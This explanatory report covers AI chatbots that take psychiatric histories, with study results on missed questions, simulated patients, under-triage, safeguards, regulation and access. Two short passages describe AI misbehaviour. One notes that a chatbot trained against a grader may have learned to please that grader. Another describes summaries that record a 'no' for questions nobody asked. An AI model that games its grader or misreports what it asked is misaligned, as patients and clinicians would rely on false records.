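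They rated the trained chatbot's interview higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. They judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the original. On a five-point scale, the largest gains were in past medical history (1.21 points) and the systems review (1.10), while questions about the presenting complaint improved by 0.82. The training helped most with background and with symptoms the patient hadn't mentioned. In the Kyoto study, most of what the chatbot with the detailed prompt but no reasoning left out was also background.

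Both versions of the chatbot had the same detailed prompt, which told them to ask one question at a time, complete the history first and make decisions last. Even with these instructions, the original chatbot typically ended the interview after eight turns, while the trained one continued for 60. However, pairs of interviews that differed more in length didn't differ significantly more in ratings, so the number of questions may have mattered less than which ones the trained chatbot asked.

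A stronger model might not need this training. The newer version of AMIE took histories that physicians rated very highly without any additional medical training, though its patients had physical complaints and weren't played by psychiatrists. Schmidgall and colleagues compared the trained chatbot only with its original version, not with larger models or clinicians. Their results show that training can fix some of this model's weaknesses in interviewing, but not how close it comes to a psychiatrist. The trained chatbot averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skills, where 3 means satisfactory and 4 favorable, and almost a third of its lists of diagnoses still fell short of an appropriate rating.

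### How much of the improvement survives outside the simulation

The same 60 cases show how results change when people replace language models. The researchers measured the effect of training by dividing the average improvement by its standard deviation across cases.

| Patient | Rater | Effect of training | Turns, trained chatbot | Turns, original chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 | 16 | 8 |
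| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 | 60 | 8 |
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | 60 | 8 |

An effect of 0.71 is still substantial, but it is only a third of the effect in the simulation. Replacing the patients lowered the effect by 0.63, and replacing the raters lowered it by another 0.77. The second drop may not mean that the psychiatrists saw a smaller improvement, because they used different rating scales and their scores may have varied more between cases, which lowers the effect by this measure.

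The automated rater may also have scored the trained chatbot too highly, because the rater belonged to the same family of models as the grader used in training. During training, a chatbot can learn what earns high scores from its grader as well as how to interview. When GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, graded the 127 simulated interviews, the trained chatbot still did better, but its lead was about 40% smaller.

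The simulation was much less useful for showing which cases training had helped with. Improvement on a case in simulation was almost unrelated to the improvement psychiatrists saw on the same case (a correlation of 0.09). A developer could use these simulated patients to tell which of two chatbots is better overall, but not to find out which kinds of patients a chatbot still has trouble with.

It is unclear why the trained chatbot needed 60 turns with psychiatrists and only 16 with simulated patients. The psychiatrists may have held back more or answered more briefly. The two settings also used different software, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the patients. The penalty for exceeding 30 turns applied only during training and automated tests, so it didn't prevent long interviews with the psychiatrists. Sixty turns is nearly twice the average for the psychiatrists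 who interviewed simulated patients in 2023, and one interview reached 165. Real patients might give up well before that.

Even the psychiatrists were imperfect substitutes for patients. Schmidgall and colleagues caution that the psychiatrists may have presented symptoms in an orderly, textbook form. Psychiatrists also know which details matter for the diagnosis, while many patients don't.

### Simulated patients who rarely say "no"

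*The Average Patient* identifies a more specific problem with simulated answers, which is that they vary too little among patients with the same total score. The researchers examined which symptoms made up each total score on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, trauma and other conditions. On the depression questionnaire, real people with fairly high totals answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions. The language models did so for no more than 4.5%, and reached the same totals by reporting nearly every symptom at a moderate level. Across the questionnaires, real people with the same total differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did.

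Imitating an illness doesn't have to produce this pattern. In one of the datasets, students had pretended to be injured to get money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" nearly as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals (0.90 times as often), while language models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

This affects what a test with simulated patients can measure. The researchers had a chatbot interview simulated patients about depression and then rate each symptom from the transcript. Patients based on real people's answers lacked 18.8% of the symptoms, and the ratings matched their profiles for 96% to 98% of symptoms. A useless system that marked every symptom as present would have scored 81% on these patients, so the test could distinguish the chatbot from such a system. But patients given only a severity, such as "moderate", lacked at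 most 0.3% of the symptoms, so the useless system would have scored almost 100% on them.

They were also sicker than their labels implied. The chatbot's rating fell within the labelled severity range for only 20% to 26% of them, compared with 42% to 61% of patients based on real answers. Scoring the chatbot against the labels would therefore make it look worse at judging severity than it was, because much of the error came from the patients.

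The models made the opposite mistake with atypical symptoms. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, 76% of real people reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of simulated patients with the same total scores. An interviewer who asked simulated patients about unexpected symptoms would find fewer than with real patients, so thorough screening would look less useful than it is.

More detailed instructions helped only a little. On the depression questionnaire, simulated patients with a one-line description had 16% of the variety of real people. Telling the model that people with equally severe symptoms differ raised this to 29%, and adding a biography instead raised it to 23%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Giving each patient a real person's pattern of symptoms worked best.

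The studies by Mohammadi and colleagues and by Schmidgall and colleagues both gave the model a detailed patient history, so their simulated patients were probably more varied than those with only a severity label. Mohammadi and colleagues based their histories on real psychiatric records. In their check with the two psychology experts, the simulated patients disclosed too much in three of 30 interviews, compared with 11 of 30 when the model had only the raw record.

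But a detailed profile doesn't guarantee accurate answers. *The Average Patient* also examines how the model described real people's symptoms. When a profile said that a symptom had occurred on "several days", the lowest level above "not at all", human raters who read the interview judged it to be more frequent than that in 75% of cases. A chatbot that asked such a patient how often the problem occurred would ask the right follow-up question but get an exaggerated answer.

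## What the gaps mean for safe use

With better prompts, scripts and training, chatbot doctors skip fewer of the questions they should ask, but they still skip some. Safe use therefore depends on someone noticing a skipped question before the omission harms the patient.

### Why a filter can't catch an omission

A safety filter is separate software that checks a chatbot's messages and blocks harmful ones before the patient sees them. For example, it can block a recommendation for a drug that is dangerous with the patient's other medicines. An omission error is harm or risk caused by a chatbot not asking a needed question. Schmidgall and colleagues argue that filters can't prevent these errors because there is no harmful text to block.

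Suppose the woman who feels down talks to a chatbot that asks about her mood, sleep, appetite and energy, but not about past highs. It concludes that she has major depression and suggests an antidepressant. Each message looks harmless, and even a filter with a rule against giving antidepressants alone to people with bipolar disorder would let the suggestion through, because without the missing question, nothing in the conversation shows that she has it.

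Software could instead check the whole conversation against a list of required topics. This would catch some omissions, but only if someone had decided beforehand what the interview must include. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore want safeguards that govern the interview, in addition to filters on what the chatbot writes.

### Patients who hide a crisis

The researchers tested safety with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behavior. Two expert panels had first agreed on 21 safety risks and 18 skills for handling difficult conversations. Some patients hid a crisis behind a harmless-sounding complaint. Others invented symptoms, demanded an unsuitable drug or refused the care they needed. Neither the trained chatbot nor the original had an external filter. A language model graded the results.

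| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: not directing a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent or emergency care | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs: not noticing or asking about signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Unsafe treatment: recommending something dangerous for this patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |

Training nearly eliminated unsafe treatment, which a filter might also have caught. But the trained chatbot still under-triaged 33 patients. According to Schmidgall and colleagues, these failures typically involved elaborate concealment, as when a patient revealed access to lethal means in the middle of a routine medical story.

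The trained chatbot missed warning signs in only about 16 of the 256 cases, so at least 17 of the 33 under-triaged patients had no missed warning sign by the grader's count. For them, the chatbot apparently noticed the danger or asked about it and still recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. A safeguard has a better chance of catching this error than a missed question, because the evidence and the recommendation are both in the record.

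As an illustration, suppose a clinic uses the trained chatbot for 1,000 intake interviews, and 50 of the patients are hiding a crisis. If it under-triaged 12.9% of them, the number would be

50 × 0.129 ≈ 6

At the original chatbot's rate of 30.5%, it would be about 15.

The rate in a real clinic could be quite different. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and many real patients in crisis will say so when asked, which would make the rate lower. But the 12.9% is a share of all 256 patients, some of whom may not have been in crisis. If only half were, the rate among patients in crisis would be 33 / 128 ≈ 26%, and at that rate the chatbot would under-triage 13 of the clinic's 50.

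The test also doesn't show whether clinicians would have done better, since none interviewed these patients. And a low under-triage rate isn't enough to make a chatbot useful, because one that sent all 1,000 patients to an emergency department would under-triage nobody.

### How an unasked question becomes a "no"

A clinician who receives a chatbot's interview may have time to read only the summary. If the summary lists "no past mania", the clinician will probably assume the patient answered the question.

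But an entry on the form may be a guess. In the Johns Hopkins pilot, GPT-4o guessed some answers even though it could choose "unclear/not addressed". It left 22% of the fields open after the chatbot's interviews and 50% after the clinicians' interviews, which had covered fewer of the topics. The form also hid four detailed items after a "no" to certain general questions, so one wrong guess could hide several other items.

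In Schmidgall and colleagues' test with psychiatrists playing patients, raters looked for invented details, including symptoms the summary listed as confirmed or denied although nobody had discussed them. They found such details in five of the original chatbot's 60 interviews and one of the trained chatbot's. The problem was uncommon in both, and the difference could be due to chance.

Such guesses are usually right, so a spot check may not reveal the problem. Suppose a chatbot never asks the 1,000 patients in the earlier invented example about past highs, but writes "no past mania" in every summary. The entry would be correct for 850 patients and wrong for the 150 with bipolar disorder.

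The false entry can also mislead the clinician, so a blank field would have been safer. A real "no" would lower the probability of bipolar disorder from 15% to 6%, but an unasked question leaves it at 15%. A clinician who mistakes the entry for the patient's answer will underestimate the risk by more than half and see less reason to ask the question.

The evidence for this account is weakest on how clinicians react. More than half of the Boston clinicians who answered a survey thought the history AMIE took had changed their visits, but the study didn't measure whether they skipped questions because of it.

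### Safeguards during and after the interview

Schmidgall and colleagues propose three safeguards: a checklist that the chatbot must complete before ending the interview, a monitor that looks for unexplored warning signs, and a clinician who verifies the results. They didn't test any of these with their chatbot. The ten GPT-4o interviews at Johns Hopkins give some idea of what each could achieve.

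A checklist that requires the chatbot to ask about suicide, past mania, substance use and physical symptoms before ending the interview could help a model that tends to stop early. At Johns Hopkins, though, a required safety question would have corrected only one interview, in which GPT-4o never asked about safety. In seven others, GPT-4o asked but changed the subject after a worrying answer, and those interviews would still have met the requirement.

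A monitor that read each conversation as it happened could have flagged those seven interviews while the patient was still there. When a disclosure needed a follow-up question, it would prompt the chatbot or alert a person. But if the monitor is another language model, it may miss the same subtle remarks. The judging model in Bentley and colleagues' study, for example, was more often too lenient than too strict on this point. If the monitor is so sensitive that it raises an alarm whenever a patient mentions being tired, staff will start to ignore it.

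Summaries should distinguish between a patient who said "no", a patient whose answer was unclear and a topic that nobody raised. This is an easy change, and PsyCIDRA's diagnostic model already must make a similar distinction before it reaches a conclusion. Quoting the patient's own words beside every "no" would also help. A clinician who could see that "no suicidal thoughts" came from "not really, I just get tired of everything sometimes" would know to ask again.

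Verification by a clinician takes time, which the other safeguards can reduce. Repeating the whole interview would catch many errors, but the chatbot would then save no time. If the clinician accepted the summary to save time, its errors would be passed on. If the summary marks the gaps, the clinician can ask about those topics and repeat the few questions for which a false "no" would be most dangerous.

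Finally, a hospital needs to know whether the chatbot still works after a change. Shi and colleagues propose that each hospital test candidate systems on simulated patients relevant to its setting, compare the systems with its own clinicians, and repeat the test after any major change to the model, prompt or workflow. A supplier may also update the underlying model even if the hospital changes nothing.

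A handful of test interviews isn't enough. If an update caused a chatbot to ignore a disclosure in 10% of interviews, the chance of seeing no such failure would be

in 10 interviews: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

in 50 interviews: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Simulated patients make it practical to run 50 interviews, but those interviews can reveal only the failures that the simulated patients can provoke. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients still need to be checked against real psychiatric intakes.

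### Three ways to use a doctor chatbot

The same omission has different consequences depending on who sees the patient next.

| | Supervised intake before a visit | Screening with referral | Unsupervised diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's task | Collect a history for a clinician | Decide who needs a clinician, and how soon | Tell the patient what is wrong |
| Who sees a clinician | Every patient | Patients the chatbot refers | Patients who seek one out |
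| Who can correct an omission | The clinician at the visit | A clinician, but only for referred patients | Often nobody |

With supervised intake, all six under-triaged patients in the example would still see a clinician, but the wait would still be a danger. Patients in the Boston study talked to AMIE up to five days before their appointments, which is too long a wait for someone in a suicidal crisis. Signs of danger therefore need to reach a person immediately, not just in a summary for the next visit.

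Supervised intake also lets a clinician see signs that text can't convey. Schmidgall and colleagues give the example of distinguishing the slowed movements of depression from the reduced expression and drive that can occur in schizophrenia. Intoxication, withdrawal and catatonia (a severe disturbance of movement and responsiveness) are also hard to recognize from typed messages. The researchers conclude that their results don't support autonomous use and that any near-term role should be to prepare a provisional history for a clinician to check.

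Screening with referral is less cautious than it may look, because it gives the chatbot the decision in which omissions matter most. If it wrongly classifies a patient as able to wait, a clinician may never see the evidence. Such a system should be set to make many unnecessary referrals to avoid missing a few crises, and patients it doesn't refer should still be able to book an appointment. But the extra referrals use up appointments, and a shortage of appointments is the usual reason for screening.

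When a chatbot diagnoses patients unsupervised, no clinician checks its work. The chatbot must ask the right questions, interpret the answers and explain its conclusion well enough for the patient to act on it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, much of the useful information was lost at that last step.

### If the alternative is no clinician

One argument against using doctor chatbots runs as follows:

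1. A doctor chatbot misses some conditions and dangers that a clinician would find.
2. Missing them harms patients.
3. Nobody should offer patients an assessment more dangerous than a clinician's.
4. Therefore, nobody should offer a doctor chatbot's assessment until it is as safe as a clinician's.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the system and the task. It fits the results from MentalHospital, but specialists rated the histories AMIE took above those taken by physicians, and routine psychiatric interviews also miss a great deal. The second premise is hard to dispute in general, but the psychiatric comparisons couldn't measure harm because they used simulated patients or actors.

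Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, that the patient could see a clinician instead. About a third of the US population lives in an area with a shortage of mental health professionals, according to federal figures cited by Shi and colleagues. Schmidgall and colleagues report that more than 75% of people with mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries receive no treatment. Even in high-income countries, fewer than one in five people with major depression receive minimally adequate care. For someone who can't get an appointment, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and what they would do without it, which may be nothing.

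That is a good reason to reject the third premise as it stands, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would help. A chatbot that wrongly reassures someone can leave them worse off than not using it. Suppose 50 people in crisis have no regular clinician, and 10 of them would go to an emergency department on their own. A chatbot correctly tells 44 to go and wrongly reassures the other 6, who stay home. If half of the 44 follow the advice, 22 people get help instead of 10. If the advice to go changes nobody's mind, about 9 of the 44 go (the same 20% as before), which is slightly worse than the 10 who would have gone without the chatbot.

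In this example, the benefit depends mostly on whether people act on good advice. The evidence isn't encouraging, since chatbots didn't help participants in Bean and colleagues' study choose the right level of care, though they weren't ill.

The access argument also has a practical difficulty, because the places that most need access tend to have the weakest safeguards. Where there are no clinicians, nobody can verify a summary, respond to an alert or treat the patient after a referral.

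Supervised intake could improve access in a different way, by saving clinicians time. If a history taken by a chatbot shortened a 60-minute intake to 45 minutes, a clinician could see four new patients in the time now needed for three. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that video appointments can't do this because they occupy the clinician for just as long. But the researchers didn't measure how much time their chatbot would save, and checking its work would take some of the time saved.

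### Professional bodies

In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the American Psychological Association tells the public that chatbots can't diagnose or treat psychological disorders. It lists incomplete assessment among the risks, since clinicians also use tone of voice, facial expression and a patient's history. It accepts that chatbots may supplement ongoing care but not replace a qualified provider. It also calls for independent audits before release and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals.

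The advisory covers only consumer tools and leaves out software that supports clinicians, so its conclusions don't extend to supervised intake. The association also wants researchers to find out whether AI can safely help patients on long waiting lists. It responds to the argument that AI improves access by warning that the promise of AI must not become an excuse to spend less on human care.

More than 52% of consumers have already used AI to diagnose themselves with a mental health condition, according to the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026). Olivia Uwamahoro, who co-chairs the association's AI group, advises against using AI for diagnosis or in a crisis. The American Psychological Association's *New APA guide lays out ways to use AI for mental health* reports that 39% of psychologists said they had talked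 with patients who had diagnosed themselves with AI. In an American Psychiatric Association survey, 77% of psychiatrists supported requiring AI therapy apps to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US.

### The FDA

The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots. However, the consulting firm Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes a product from UpDoc as a cleared language-model function. The two sources may define generative AI devices differently, since Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

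At a November 2025 meeting on mental health devices, the FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating depression. They wanted a healthcare provider to fully evaluate the patient first, including for physical causes, and wanted studies of the device to account for false negatives (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

The advisers then considered a version that would diagnose and treat depression without any clinician. They were more comfortable with using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and suggested that trials might need to show that it performed as well as a device with human involvement. A limit to mild cases would be hard to enforce because someone has to establish that a case is mild, and a person with mild symptoms today may have had a manic episode last year.

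In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. It is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The paper ranks risk by how directly a device steers or takes action and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also considers evaluating devices somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians, with standard tests followed by confirmation in more realistic settings, such as interviews with standardized patients.

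According to Innolitics, the proposed tests cover follow-up questions, the completeness of the differential diagnosis and settling on a diagnosis too early. These areas are similar to the gaps found in the interview studies. The tests would also penalize too little or too much escalation. The FDA would test the finished product instead of the underlying model alone, and adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer wouldn't make it count as less directive.

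The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, favors this because a study before launch tests only one version of a product, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. But omissions are hard to catch this way. If a chatbot never asks about mania, the patient won't report the missing question, and a reviewer who reads the transcript may not notice it either. Monitoring would need to follow what happened to patients, including those the chatbot reassured.

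Patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). An analysis by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which chatbot functions are medical devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Formal guidance could take months or years.

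### Europe and the US states

The European Union relies mainly on its general rules for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that its maker intends for diagnosis is a medical device and generally needs independent review before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need such a review as high-risk, which brings further duties. The device rules depend on the maker's stated purpose, so they may not cover a general chatbot that people use to diagnose themselves.

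US states have taken different approaches. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 reserves therapy services, including diagnosis, for licensed professionals and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions independently. In Utah, the virtual clinic Legion Health plans a pilot in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). These patients already have a diagnosis and a treatment, so the AI has less to find out than in a first interview. It would still need to ask about new suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, because a patient's condition may have changed since the last visit.
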